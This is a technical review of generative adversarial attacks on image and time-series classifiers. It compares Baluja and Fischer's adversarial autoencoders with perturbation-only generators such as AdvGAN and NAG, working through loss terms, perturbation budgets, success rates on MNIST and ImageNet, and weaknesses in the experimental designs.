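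$$L_{\mathrm{fool}} + a\,L_{\mathrm{GAN}} + b\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; \lVert G(x) \rVert_2 - c)\big].$$

$L_{\mathrm{GAN}}$ is small when the discriminator classifies altered images as real, and $a$ and $b$ are weights. The last term penalizes changes larger than a threshold $c$, in proportion to the excess.

A discriminator alone wouldn't keep the result close to the original, because a completely different but realistic photograph could pass just as well. In AdvGAN, the result stays close mainly because of the size penalty, and adding the network's output to the original makes a small change easy to produce. Baluja and Fischer had mentioned a discriminator as a possible future addition. Poursaeed and colleagues combined one with their fooling loss to produce a single pattern meant to fool the classifier on most images, and got worse results.

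Xiao and colleagues did find an advantage for their full loss, which includes a discriminator. They compared three losses on handwritten digits, with the same limit of 0.3 on the change to any pixel. Attacks succeeded 86.2% of the time with the fooling loss and a plain $L_2$ penalty, 91.1% when the penalty had a threshold, and 98.3% with the full loss. They describe the plain version as similar to Baluja and Fischer's objective, but that version has no reranking, and the formula they give for it has no adjustable weight on the size of the change. A larger or smaller weight might have narrowed the gap. All three losses train a network that outputs a perturbation, so the experiment doesn't show how an adversarial autoencoder would have done.

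Their main result on photographs is a 100% success rate against Inception-v3, with a random wrong target class for each image and an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.01. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that is about two and a half brightness steps, a quarter of the limit in the two previous comparisons. The test used only 100 images, so the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%.

Participants also viewed each pair of images for two seconds and then picked the one that looked more realistic. They picked the altered image 49.4% of the time, about what guessing would give. This is direct evidence that the changes were hard to notice, while pixel distance is only indirect evidence.

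### One pixel under each rule

Changing a pixel from 0.50 to 0.80 exceeds a perturbation budget of 10/255, or about 0.039. The adversarial autoencoder can still output 0.80, but it incurs a reconstruction penalty. With squared error and $\beta = 0.01$, this pixel adds 0.0009 to the loss. The change lowers the total loss if it reduces the fooling loss by more than that amount.

Clipping moves the pixel to 0.539, the edge of the permitted range. Rescaling shrinks every change in the image by the same factor. If the pixel's proposed change of 0.30 is the largest in the image, that factor is about 7.7, and the pixel again ends at 0.539.

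The two hard limits give different results for the rest of the image. Suppose a second pixel, also at 0.50, should rise by 0.02:

| Method | First pixel, proposed value 0.80 | Second pixel, proposed value 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial autoencoder | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Clipping | 0.539 | 0.52 |
| Rescaling under $L_\infty$ | 0.539 | 0.5026 |

Clipping keeps the second pixel's change of 0.02 because it is already within the budget. Rescaling reduces it to 0.0026, less than one brightness step. Because rescaling shrinks every change by the same factor, one extreme pixel can weaken an attack across the whole picture. A proposed change of 0.01, for example, would shrink to a third of a step and disappear when the attacker saved the image as an ordinary file.

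Rescaling preserves the pattern of changes because it keeps their relative sizes the same, while clipping flattens the pattern by reducing only the large changes. Rescaling gives the permitted image closest to the proposed one under an $L_2$ budget, but clipping does so under an $L_\infty$ budget, so the rescaled image in this example is further from the proposed image than necessary.

A generator that trains with rescaling can avoid the waste by making its changes more even. Poursaeed and colleagues saw something like this when they trained a generator to output one pattern for all images. The pattern used the full allowance at each pixel under an $L_\infty$ limit, but contained a bird-like shape concentrated in one corner under an $L_2$ limit.

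During training, AdvGAN would keep the value 0.80, like the autoencoder, and be penalized only if the total change exceeded its threshold. But Xiao and colleagues set their evaluation limits in $L_\infty$, which measures the largest change to any pixel, and an $L_2$ penalty doesn't control that. In a 784-pixel digit image, changing every pixel by 0.3 gives an $L_2$ distance of 8.4. Turning 70 pixels from black to white gives about the same distance and could easily add a stroke.

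*NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2017) also sets a hard limit, but without clipping or rescaling. It multiplies the output of its generator's final tanh by the budget, so each change lies between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. Because this tanh applies only to the change, it doesn't darken white pixels as the tanh in the P-ATN formula does. The generator takes random numbers as input, not the image. At a budget of 10, its patterns still changed between 78% and 96% of labels on average, depending on which of seven classifiers it was trained to attack.

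### Soft penalties and hard budgets

A soft penalty allows larger changes on harder images but still discourages needless ones. A hard budget with no other penalty penalizes no change within the limit, whether it is one brightness step or ten. Training therefore doesn't discourage the generator from changing an image up to the limit, even when a much smaller change would have been enough.

A hard budget makes it possible to compare attacks. Two methods that both report results at 10 steps use the same budget, which a shared value of $\beta$ doesn't guarantee. Success under a soft penalty is hard to interpret without the distribution of distances. The average distance isn't enough, because a few badly damaged images can account for many of the successes.

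An attacker can both penalise the size of the change and cap it. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, train a generator in the form $x + G(x)$ with a penalty on the $L_2$ distance, which discourages unnecessary changes. They also clip the change to a fixed budget after each optimisation step. They attack encoders, networks that turn images into features for other models to use, so their fooling loss compares features instead of class probabilities.

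The limit on how far an image can change must be measured from the original image. *PAR-AdvGAN* (2025) reports that the perturbation grows rapidly when AdvGAN runs repeatedly on its own output, because each round treats the last result as a new image. If each round can change a pixel by up to 10 intensity levels, five rounds can change it by 50. *PAR-AdvGAN* addresses this partly by giving the generator information about the original image. Clipping the output to a fixed range around the original would also stop the drift, whether the generator rebuilds the image or adds a perturbation.

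### How skip connections blur the distinction

A skip connection passes the values in one layer to a later layer, bypassing the layers between them. The P-ATN formula contains one that runs from the input to the output. Baluja and Fischer's autoencoders for photographs have no skip connection from input to output.

Many designs fall between rebuilding the input and adding a perturbation. The U-Net, one of two architectures that Poursaeed and colleagues tried, is an encoder and decoder with skip connections that let fine detail pass from the early layers to the late ones without going through the narrow middle. If a U-Net outputs a complete image, its last layers can learn to copy that detail and add a small change. It then outputs a full image as an autoencoder does, but works much like a perturbation-only generator, although nothing forces it to copy accurately.

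The ResNet generator that Poursaeed and colleagues preferred for most experiments has residual blocks, which add a layer's input to its output, between its downsampling and upsampling layers. These blocks carry forward the detail that downsampling has kept but can't restore what it has lost. The photograph still keeps its sharpness because the generator outputs only a difference, which is added to the original.

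A generator that only outputs a perturbation may also have to reconstruct part of the input, as an autoencoder does. To erase a dark line from a white page, for example, it has to output the line's negative in the right place and at the right strength, which requires reconstructing the line. The more of the original an attack removes, the more the generator has to reconstruct. Poursaeed and colleagues noticed features of the input image in their perturbations.

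A comparison of the designs should report whether the network outputs a rebuilt input or a perturbation, where the original input enters the network, and what limits the change. An autoencoder with skip connections and clipping may have more in common with a perturbation-only generator than with the networks of 2017.

### When each design is the better choice

The adversarial autoencoder suits an attacker who wants to rebuild the image, because it can remove a texture, redraw an outline or alter an object's shading without first cancelling the original pixels. In Baluja and Fischer's test on photographs, the autoencoders also fooled the classifier more often than the perturbation-only networks did.

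An autoencoder's freedom to rebuild the image is most useful when similarity isn't measured pixel by pixel. If an attacker shifts a photograph sideways by one pixel, a viewer sees no difference, but pixels along sharp edges may change by half the brightness range or more. A generator that can change each pixel by at most 10/255 cannot produce that image. An autoencoder could, if its reconstruction loss tolerated small shifts. Baluja and Fischer mention a perceptual loss as an option, but their experiments use $L_2$ distance, which penalises the shifted edges heavily.

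The best argument for a perturbation-only generator with a hard budget is that it limits how much the image can change, even when the network performs badly. Given an unfamiliar kind of image, an autoencoder may return a blur. The perturbation-only generator may fail to fool the classifier, but it can't change the image by more than the budget. The attacker gets this guarantee without training the network to reproduce images, and can state it in a form that other researchers can match.

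A sparse attack limits how many pixels may change, which practically requires adding a perturbation rather than rebuilding the input. An autoencoder that makes even invisible errors in every pixel has changed them all and exceeded the limit. The generator in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) instead outputs a sparse perturbation, which leaves the other pixels unchanged.

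### What recent generators output

Recent papers mostly train a network to output a perturbation, with a hard limit on its size. *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes existing generative methods for multi-target attacks as networks that take an image and a target class and output a perturbation within an $L_\infty$ limit. Because the target class is an input, one network can serve many targets. *GENADA* (2026) trains a generator to output perturbations for time series.

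*Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) combines addition with clipping. Its generator receives the original $x$ and an example image $x_t$ of what the classifier should see. The method adds the output to the original, blurs the sum with a smoothing filter $\mathcal{W}$, and clips the result to the permitted range:

$$x' = \mathrm{Clip}\big(\mathcal{W} \cdot (x + G(x_t, x)),\; x - \epsilon,\; x + \epsilon\big).$$

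The filter blurs the original along with the perturbation, so the proposed image loses some sharpness, as an autoencoder's output does. Clipping then keeps each pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value. Naseer and colleagues also smoothed their generator's output before clipping. The smoothing made the attack stronger against classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples but slightly weaker against ordinary classifiers.

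Some recent attacks still generate complete images. In *AIM* (2025), the generator takes the original and a guiding image and outputs the adversarial image itself. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026) contrasts its trained attack with perturbation-based ones. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes generators of additive perturbations from generators of adversarial inputs, and notes that only some of the latter have a distance limit.

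Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, cover more than a hundred attacks that rely on transfer. Their category for trained generators includes both those that rebuild the input and those that add a perturbation. They test under a common $L_\infty$ limit of 16/255, which they describe as usual practice. At that limit, the pixel at 0.50 could rise to 0.563. If an autoencoder has only a soft penalty, its output must be clipped to the limit before it can be tested this way, and clipping may make the attack much less effective if the autoencoder wasn't trained with it.

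## Controlled experiments on handwritten digits

Baluja and Fischer tried the adversarial autoencoder on MNIST digits before turning to photographs. The digits are grayscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, small enough that the researchers could train many networks and vary one setting at a time.

They began by training five classifiers on the same data, with accuracies between 98.5% and 99.1%. They wanted varied architectures that performed about equally well, though more accurate digit classifiers are easy to build. One of the five, the primary classifier, was the frozen target in most of the experiments.

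Each autoencoder had one target digit, so Baluja and Fischer trained ten networks for each combination of three architectures and three values of $\beta$, 90 in all, with $\alpha$ fixed at 1.5. Network a has only fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. Networks b and c both start with three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. Network b then ends with a fully connected layer, while network c rebuilds the image in stages, through grids of 7 by 7 and 14 by 14.

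### Success rates and the effect of beta

An attack succeeds if the primary classifier gives the rebuilt digit the target label. Images that it already labelled as the target don't count. Averaged over the ten target digits, the success rates were:

| Network | $\beta = 0.010$ | $\beta = 0.005$ | $\beta = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (fully connected) | 69.1% | 84.1% | 95.9% |
| b (convolutional, then fully connected) | 61.8% | 77.7% | 89.2% |
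| c (convolutional throughout) | 66.6% | 82.5% | 91.4% |

Lowering $\beta$ makes the attacks succeed more often for every architecture. For network a, a tenfold reduction lowers the failure rate from 30.9% of images to 4.1%. The digits also become less faithful to the originals, which Baluja and Fischer show in pictures but don't measure. Without that measurement, it's unclear whether network a attacks better than the other two or just alters the digits more.

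The averages also hide differences between pairs of digits. Baluja and Fischer found examples of a 0 that their network could turn into a 1 at the two smaller values of $\beta$, but none at $\beta = 0.010$. This is likely because a 1 has its stroke where a 0 has its hole, so the network would have to add ink there and erase much of the ring.

In the successful examples from network c at $\beta = 0.005$, the background stays empty, without the speckled noise that many earlier attacks added. Most digits keep their general shape. Typically, part of a light stroke becomes darker, and vertical strokes often stand out more, especially when the target is 1.

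That description comes from Baluja and Fischer, who didn't ask other people to label the altered digits. This matters more for digits than for photographs, because a few dark pixels can close the top of a 4 and make it a 9. The classifier would then be right to call it a 9, but the image would still count as a successful attack. The risk grows as $\beta$ falls, so some of the rise in success rate from 69.1% to 95.9% could come from digits that have changed class.

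A failure can have two causes. The penalty on distance may be so strong that a near-copy has a lower loss than any image that fools the classifier. Or an image that fools the classifier at a lower loss may exist, but the network, which uses one set of weights for all digits, may not produce it. The large gains from lowering $\beta$ suggest that the penalty accounts for many of the failures at $\beta = 0.010$. To separate the two causes, one could minimise the same loss for each image individually, with the same $\beta$, and count how many of the network's failures disappear. Baluja and Fischer didn't run this or any other per-input attack on the digits. They also didn't train a perturbation-only generator on the digits, so they compared the two designs only on photographs.

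### What happens to the other classes

Reranking is meant to keep the other digits in their original order, so Baluja and Fischer also measured how often the original class ended up in second place and how far the ranks of the non-target classes shifted. Both measures below cover only successful attacks. Each cell gives the values for $\beta$ = 0.010, 0.005 and 0.001.

| Network | Original class in second place | Average rank difference over nine classes |
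|---|---|---|
| a | 91.7%, 93.4%, 95.3% | 0.99, 1.04, 1.13 |
| b | 93.8%, 95.8%, 97.4% | 0.87, 0.89, 0.93 |
| c | 95.5%, 96.6%, 97.5% | 0.85, 0.90, 0.97 |

A rank difference of 1 presumably means a class moves one place on average. Shuffling nine classes at random would move each about three places on average, so the networks preserve much of the order.

As $\beta$ falls, the original class ranks second more often, but the order of the other classes gets slightly worse. The fooling loss may explain this. Suppose the classifier gives a 3 a probability of 0.998, with 0.001 for 8 and 0.0005 for 5. With 7 as the target, reranking sets the desired probabilities to about 0.60 for 7, 0.40 for 3, 0.0004 for 8 and 0.0002 for 5. An output of 1 for 7 and 0 for everything else would miss these values by a squared distance of about 0.32. An output that matched them but swapped 8 and 5 would miss by less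 than a ten-millionth.

The loss thus trains the network to put the original class second but has almost no influence on the order of the classes below it when the classifier is confident. That order probably stays the same because the image hasn't changed much. A smaller $\beta$ gives the fooling loss more weight, which helps put the original class second, but also permits larger changes to the image, which disturb the order of the lower classes. If this is right, a network trained with one-hot targets might preserve the lower ranks just as well if it changed the digits as little.

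### Transfer to other classifiers

Baluja and Fischer tested whether a chosen wrong label transfers, where Szegedy and colleagues had counted any wrong label. They took adversarial digits made for the primary classifier and ran them through the other four. They then trained new autoencoders against three classifiers at once, which left two classifiers for testing. An asterisk marks a classifier that the autoencoder trained against:

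| Classifier | Convolutional layers | Accuracy | Trained against one, $\beta = 0.005$ | Trained against three, $\beta = 0.010$ | Trained against three, $\beta = 0.005$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | two, 5×5 | 98.6% | 82.5%* | 89.9%* | 93.6%* |
| Alternate 0 | two, 5×5 | 98.5% | 15.7% | 37.9% | 34.7% |
| Alternate 1 | three, 4×4 | 98.9% | 16.1% | 83.9%* | 88.1%* |
| Alternate 2 | three, 3×3 | 99.1% | 7.7% | 78.7%* | 82.7%* |
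| Alternate 3 | one, 3×3 | 98.5% | 28.9% | 70.2% | 64.1% |

The paper labels the single-classifier results as network b's, but the success rate and both second-place rates on the primary classifier (82.5%, 96.6% and 79.7%) match network c's in the main results. Network b's rates there are 77.7%, 95.8% and 74.5%. The label is probably a mistake, and it doesn't affect the comparison between classifiers.

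The attack depends heavily on the classifier it was trained against. Alternate 0 has the same layers as the primary classifier and differs only in its random starting weights, yet the success rate drops from 82.5% on the primary to 15.7% on Alternate 0. Sharing the primary's architecture did not make Alternate 0 easier to fool than Alternate 1, which has different layers. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* calls the transfer "fairly poor", which is reasonable for an attacker who needs a particular label. But the success rate is still far above chance, because the classifiers are so accurate that an alternate would output a given wrong target for at most about 0.3% of unaltered digits.

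When the attack did transfer, the original class ranked second in 82% to 89% of cases. Baluja and Fischer take this as a sign that these images had changed little.

The second-place figures also reflect some errors that the success rate leaves out. For Alternate 2, the original class came second on 8.4% of all images, although the attack succeeded on only 7.7%. In roughly 2% of cases, then, the classifier chose a wrong digit that wasn't the target. It would have misclassified some of these images without an attack. Baluja and Fischer don't give the full rate of wrong labels, so their transfer results can't be compared directly with those of Szegedy and colleagues.

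Training against three classifiers more than doubled the success rate on both unseen ones. At $\beta = 0.010$, the rate reached 37.9% on Alternate 0 and 70.2% on Alternate 3. Baluja and Fischer suggest that more classifiers might raise transfer further, but they tried no more than three.

If training against three classifiers adds up their fooling losses but keeps one reconstruction loss, the effective $\beta$ for each classifier is a third as large, and the network may alter the digits more. Baluja and Fischer don't specify whether they add or average the fooling losses. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* gives averaging as an example, which would avoid the problem. The reconstruction penalty may have been looser, however, since at $\beta = 0.010$ the success rate on the primary classifier rose to 89.9%, from 66.6% or less when networks b and c trained against that classifier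 alone.

However, larger changes to the images are unlikely to explain the better transfer. When Baluja and Fischer halved $\beta$ to 0.005, which allowed larger changes, the success rate rose on all three training classifiers but fell on both unseen ones, from 37.9% to 34.7% and from 70.2% to 64.1%. The network apparently used the extra freedom to exploit the three training classifiers more closely. This is only one comparison, and the difference is modest, but it suggests that the gain came from the variety of classifiers rather than from greater distortion.

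Most of the altered digits fooled all three training classifiers. At $\beta = 0.010$, 10.1%, 16.1% and 21.3% of the digits failed to fool the respective classifiers, so at least 52.5% fooled all three, even if no digit failed on more than one. Most digits fooled only one of the two unseen classifiers, so an attacker who doesn't know which classifier is in use can't assume that a digit that fools one unseen classifier will fool another.

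### Adding the classifier's hidden activations

In the experiments so far, the autoencoder received only the image. Baluja and Fischer also tried giving it the activations of the classifier's last hidden layer on the original image. They expected this to help because the autoencoder has to preserve the classifier's ranking, and the activations carry information about that ranking. They left out the convolutional layers, which have too many units to be practical.

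The success rates hardly changed overall. Network b improved at every $\beta$, by 1.2 to 6.3 percentage points. Network a got slightly worse each time, but network c improved twice and got worse once. At $\beta = 0.001$ the rates were 95.4% for a, 92.4% for b and 93.1% for c.

The second-place rate improved more consistently, rising for every architecture at every $\beta$ by 1.5 to 3.1 points and reaching between 98.1% and 99.0% at $\beta = 0.001$. Each figure averages ten networks, so a single lucky training run is unlikely to explain the increase. Baluja and Fischer speculate that the autoencoder uses the activations to identify which class it has to keep in second place. The improvement is small given that the attacker now has to run the classifier on every image before attacking it.

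### Ten networks in parallel and in series

For the parallel test, Baluja and Fischer gave each of 1,000 test digits to all ten networks (architecture c, $\beta = 0.005$). All ten succeeded on 283 digits.

That is more than one would expect if the attacks succeeded independently. Each digit needs only nine attacks, because one of the ten targets is its own class. If each attack had an independent 82.5% chance of success, all nine would succeed with probability $0.825^9 \approx 0.177$, or on about 177 digits in 1,000. If some targets are harder than others, the expected number is even lower. A digit that one network can alter successfully is therefore more likely to be vulnerable to the others. At least one network failed on each of the other 717 digits, so an attacker who needs one specific wrong label may fail on a digit that would have been easy to turn into something else.

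In the serial test, the first network altered the original digit towards 0, the second altered the result towards 1, and so on up to 9. All ten steps succeeded on 741 of 1,000 digits, which corresponds to a success rate of about 97% per step.

The higher number doesn't mean a better attack, because by the end most digits were severely degraded and usually unrecognisable. Baluja and Fischer explain that each network weakens the strokes that support the current label and adds only a few new pixels, so the digit fades. With less of the original left, the next attack is easier. The reconstruction loss compares each output only with that network's own input, so the changes build up, much as they do when AdvGAN runs repeatedly on its own output.

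Chaining the networks also failed to produce the intended ranking. After an 8 passed through the first two networks, the classifier should have ranked 1 first, 0 second and 8 third. But each network had trained on ordinary digits and hadn't learned to preserve the faint changes that an earlier network made. Baluja and Fischer suggest training on digits that other networks have already altered, but leave this for future work.

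### Related tests on digits and time series

Pham and colleagues (2021) come closest to repeating the digit experiment. They attack MNIST classifiers with an autoencoder called AE4DNN, which trains on a balanced subset of the training set and then attacks the remaining images, new images and other classifiers. Their comparison includes Baluja and Fischer's adversarial autoencoder and two per-input attacks, the optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues and the $L_2$ attack of Carlini and Wagner. The 2017 digit study lacked per-input baselines.

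Hayes and Danezis also used a trained network for an untargeted attack on digits. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that the attack cut a classifier's accuracy from 99.4% to 0.77%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 6.8%. These results support the idea that one trained network can fool a classifier on nearly every digit. They don't measure reranking or success at reaching a chosen target, because a drop in accuracy counts every wrong label.

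None of the five classifiers in the 2017 study were trained against adversarial examples. A public MNIST contest shows how much such training matters. Its target classifier had been trained this way, and contestants couldn't see its weights. The contest ranks attacks by how many digits the classifier still gets right. Xiao and colleagues took first place with AdvGAN, which left the classifier 92.76% accurate, or wrong on only about 7% of digits.

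The fullest reuse of the 2017 objective is on time series. Karim and colleagues attacked classifiers on 42 public datasets, including heart recordings and sensor readings. This isn't an exact replication, because their network takes a gradient as an extra input. They conclude that all 42 datasets were susceptible, but the threshold for susceptibility is low. On the Trace dataset, with class 1 as the target, three of the four attacks found no adversarial examples and the fourth found one. Changing the target to class 2 raised the counts to 9, 3, 1 and 37, so the choice of target can determine whether a dataset appears vulnerable.

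Karim and colleagues report how many adversarial examples they found but not how many attempts they made, so their results don't give success rates. Their main counts come from the same series that they used to train the attacking network, though a separate test on new series also found adversarial examples. They count any change from a correct label as a success, which is a looser standard than requiring a change to a chosen digit.

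Comparisons within a dataset are more informative because the number of series stays the same. Attacking a convolutional classifier directly produced more adversarial examples than attacking a surrogate on 37 of the 42 datasets. On one set of fetal heart recordings, the direct attack produced 915 adversarial examples and the surrogate attack produced 28. The direct attack also made smaller changes, with a mean squared error of 0.021 compared with 0.084. The gap between the attacks agrees with the poor transfer between digit classifiers. However, the surrogate attack was also at a disadvantage because it learned only from the classifier's labels, not its probabilities.

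Harford, Karim and Darabi (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multivariate Time Series*, extended the method to data with several channels and found both target classifiers susceptible on all 18 datasets. This broadens the evidence but is not an independent check, because the team overlaps with the earlier one and uses the same modified network.

*GENADA* does include per-input attacks, but it tests a generator that outputs only a perturbation, not an autoencoder. It uses three two-class time-series datasets, with three classifiers per dataset, and counts every changed label as a success. The single-pass generator beat the one-step fast gradient sign method in six of the nine cases, but the ten-step version of that method beat the generator in six of nine, sometimes by a wide margin. On household electricity data, the ten-step version changed 88.7% of a convolutional classifier's labels, compared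 with 45.6% for the generator.

The comparison favours the generator in two ways. *GENADA* reports the best result among several generator architectures for each case, and the choice of architecture made a large difference. Also, in one of the three cases where the generator performed better, the ten-step attack changed only 11.3% of labels, while the single-step attack changed 36.1%. More steps within the same budget should normally change more labels, so the ten-step baseline was probably not working properly. The test sets are also small, with between 150 and 370 series each. On this evidence, a trained generator is usually stronger than one gradient step and weaker than ten, at least for short time series with two classes.

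## The direct comparison on ImageNet photographs

Baluja and Fischer trained both designs against the same classifier in only one experiment, which used ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The target classifier was Inception ResNet v2. On the 50,000 validation photographs, its top prediction is wrong 19.9% of the time, and the correct class is missing from its top five predictions 4.9% of the time.

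The researchers built four architectures:

| Architecture | Parameters | How it shrinks the image | How it produces the output | Trained as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-Deconv | 3.4 million | Early layers of the target classifier, starting from their trained weights | Deconvolution | Both designs |
| Resize-Conv | 3.8 million | Convolution and resizing | Resizing and convolution | Autoencoder |
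| Conv-Deconv | 12.8 million | Convolution | Deconvolution | Autoencoder |
| Conv-FC | 233.7 million | Convolution | Two fully connected layers | Perturbation only |

A deconvolution is a layer that turns a small grid of values into a larger one. The layers listed for Resize-Conv halve the image three times but double it only twice, so the printed list probably omits a layer.

Base-Deconv is the only architecture trained both ways, so there are five combinations. Each was trained for four target classes (binoculars, soccer ball, volcano and zebra), making 20 networks in all. All use $\beta = 0.01$, $\alpha = 1.5$ and a learning rate of 0.0001. Each network trained for 6,400 steps on batches of 20 photographs, which covered about a tenth of the training set. This took hours, compared with weeks for the classifier. Baluja and Fischer then passed 1,000 validation photographs through each network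 and counted how often the classifier's first choice was the target class.

### Success rates

The averages in the last two columns aren't in the paper; they are simple arithmetic on its figures.

| Network | Binoculars | Soccer ball | Volcano | Zebra | Average | Average without volcano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation, Base-Deconv | 66.0% | 56.5% | 0.2% | 43.2% | 41.5% | 55.2% |
| Perturbation, Conv-FC | 79.9% | 78.8% | 0.0% | 85.6% | 61.1% | 81.4% |
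| Autoencoder, Base-Deconv | 83.0% | 92.1% | 88.1% | 88.2% | 87.9% | 87.8% |
| Autoencoder, Resize-Conv | 69.8% | 61.4% | 91.1% | 80.2% | 75.6% | 70.5% |
| Autoencoder, Conv-Deconv | 56.6% | 75.0% | 87.3% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 70.2% |

Baluja and Fischer conclude that autoencoding is better, both in success rate and in how reliably the networks train. Their best evidence is Base-Deconv, where both methods use the same layers and differ only in how they use the output. The autoencoder has a higher success rate on every target class, by 17 to 88 percentage points. Chance in the choice of the 1,000 test photographs accounts for about three points either way, so these gaps are real for these 20 networks.

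Most of autoencoding's lead in the wider comparison comes from the volcano target, though. A success rate of 0.2% is two photographs in 1,000, and with 1,000 classes the classifier would call about one ordinary photograph in 1,000 a volcano anyway, so the two perturbation-only networks with this target learned nothing useful. Averaged over all the networks of each design, autoencoding leads by 79.3% to 51.3%. Without volcano, it leads by 76.2% to 68.3%. On each of the three remaining targets, Conv-FC comes second of the five, behind the Base-Deconv autoencoder and ahead of the other two autoencoders.

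It's unclear whether the comparison should include volcano. A design that sometimes fails to train has a real drawback, and an attacker would want to know about it. But Baluja and Fischer also used volcano to choose the settings. They ran grid searches over the learning rate, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with volcano as the only target, stopping each run after 1,600 steps, and then used the best values for everything. They don't specify which architectures they included in the search. Two of the three autoencoders have their best result on volcano, while both perturbation-only networks fail on it completely, as one would expect if the search had favoured settings that suit autoencoders. If the search did include perturbation-only networks, it's odd that it ended on values at which they fail.

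The fooling loss suggests one way for a perturbation-only network to get stuck. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph's original class a probability of 0.9 and volcano 0.0001, with the rest spread over the other classes. Reranking sets the targets to about 0.57 for volcano and 0.38 for the original class. The slope of the squared loss with respect to volcano's raw score has volcano's current probability as a factor, so it is tiny. The initial gradient that lowers the original class's raw score is over 400 times larger than the one that raises volcano's. The network can also reduce the loss just by making the classifier less certain. If the original class drops to 0.38 and the remainder spreads over all the other classes, the fooling loss falls from 0.60 to 0.33 with hardly any probability on volcano.

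A perturbation-only network starts in this position because its first outputs are close to the original photographs. An autoencoder starts from meaningless images, which contain nothing to make the classifier favour the original class, so it may be able to raise the target's probability before the photograph becomes recognisable. This guess would explain why some perturbation-only runs stall, but not why volcano was the target that failed, since three of the four targets trained well enough from the same kind of start.

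Each figure in the table also comes from a single training run, so it is unclear how much the rates would vary with different random starting weights. A network that failed once might succeed on a second attempt. A fairer test would choose settings separately for each design, using classes that don't appear in the results, and repeat every run a few times.

Conv-FC also has nearly 70 times as many parameters as Base-Deconv, so its strong results on three classes don't show that adding a perturbation works as well as rebuilding the image when the networks are the same size. Among the autoencoders, however, the smallest, Base-Deconv, did best. Its first layers already recognise the features the target classifier uses before training begins, which is a considerable advantage when training lasts only 6,400 steps. Baluja and Fischer didn't train a version with random starting weights, so we don't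 know how much this helped.

### What the success rates leave out

Baluja and Fischer don't report how much any of the networks altered the photographs, but they describe the perturbation-only networks as much better at preserving the original image. If the autoencoders changed the photographs more, some of their extra success may come from those larger changes, even with the shared $\beta$.

Base-Deconv trained to reconstruct photographs without the fooling loss would have been a useful control. Blur may weaken the evidence for the original class, so that a smaller misleading signal is enough to make the classifier output "zebra", though blur alone won't do that. Checking how often the classifier still labels the control's reconstructions correctly would show how much the blur helps.

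The comparison also lacks a per-input attack on these photographs, so it doesn't show how close the network's 88% success rate is to the best possible. If optimising each photograph separately, with the same loss and $\beta$, succeeded 99% of the time, the network would be missing many feasible attacks. If that optimisation succeeded only 89% of the time, the network would be almost as good as it could be.

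Baluja and Fischer also don't report how often the original class stayed in second place or whether the altered photographs fooled any other classifier, though they measured both on digits. The second-place rate would have been especially interesting with 1,000 classes, because they use the order of the classes to explain where the perturbation-only networks place their changes.

### One pattern for every photograph

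Both perturbation-only architectures learned to mostly ignore their input. Each network adds nearly the same pattern in the same place to every photograph, usually along the edges or in a corner. With soccer ball as the target, Conv-FC adds a faint piece of a soccer ball to the lower left. Baluja and Fischer show this in four photographs, and in some of them the classifier's output did not change. They compare the results to DeepDream, a Google technique that repeatedly adjusts a picture to strengthen whatever a network detects in it, until recognisable shapes appear.

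These networks came close to producing a universal perturbation, a single fixed pattern that fools a classifier on most images. Poursaeed and colleagues later trained a generator specifically to produce such patterns. When the target was a chosen wrong label, the patterns also contained shapes resembling that class. A pattern that has to work on every photograph can't rely on the details of any one of them, so it must contain evidence for the target class.

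If a network adds the same pattern every time, an attacker could save the pattern and add it to new photographs without using the network again. Baluja and Fischer didn't try this, though it would have been an easy way to measure how complete the collapse was. They write only that the pattern is approximately the same.

They attribute Conv-FC's behaviour to its last layer, which has separate weights for every pixel and colour channel and can therefore specify a particular output at each position. Such a layer normally also adds a learned constant to each output value, and those 268,203 constants are enough to store a whole picture regardless of the input.

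Base-Deconv has no such layer, and its architecture may explain why its patterns end up at the borders. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so without using the photograph's content, it can't distinguish one place in the middle of the picture from another. It can distinguish the borders, because it pads its grids there with extra values that the filters can detect. A pattern that has a definite location but doesn't depend on the photograph would then have to be near an edge or corner.

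Another explanation, from Baluja and Fischer, is that a pattern at the border leaves the main object intact, so the classifier's other top choices stay in order and the fooling loss stays low. This is plausible for Conv-FC, which could draw its soccer ball anywhere. But the bird-like shape that Poursaeed and colleagues found was also in a corner, and their untargeted loss doesn't reward keeping the other classes in order, so reranking can't be the only reason for such placement. A direct test would be to train Conv-FC with a one-hot target and see whether the ball moves to the middle.

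If a viewer can see part of a ball in the corner, "soccer ball" is not an entirely wrong answer, just as a 4 with a closed top in the digit experiment may really have become a 9. Conv-FC's 78.8% success rate for the soccer ball target may therefore also overstate how often it truly fools the classifier. Nobody asked viewers what they saw.

A network may settle on one pattern even when others would also fool the classifier. Baluja and Fischer report that the patterns differ substantially between the two perturbation-only architectures. Mopuri and colleagues assume that a classifier has a space of such patterns, and they built their generator to cover it.

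### How the autoencoders change a photograph

The autoencoders spread their changes over much more of the picture and alter each photograph differently. In a photograph of a space shuttle, Conv-Deconv darkened the lines on the tarmac and made them less regular, a little like stripes, and the classifier labelled it a zebra. Baluja and Fischer point out that no person would make that mistake. In a photograph of a dog, Conv-Deconv put a few orange speckles on the face but none on the background, and the classifier labelled it a volcano.

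The autoencoders often replace lost fine detail with new detail that contains the adversarial perturbation. An altered photograph can therefore look about as textured as the original even though the texture is different.

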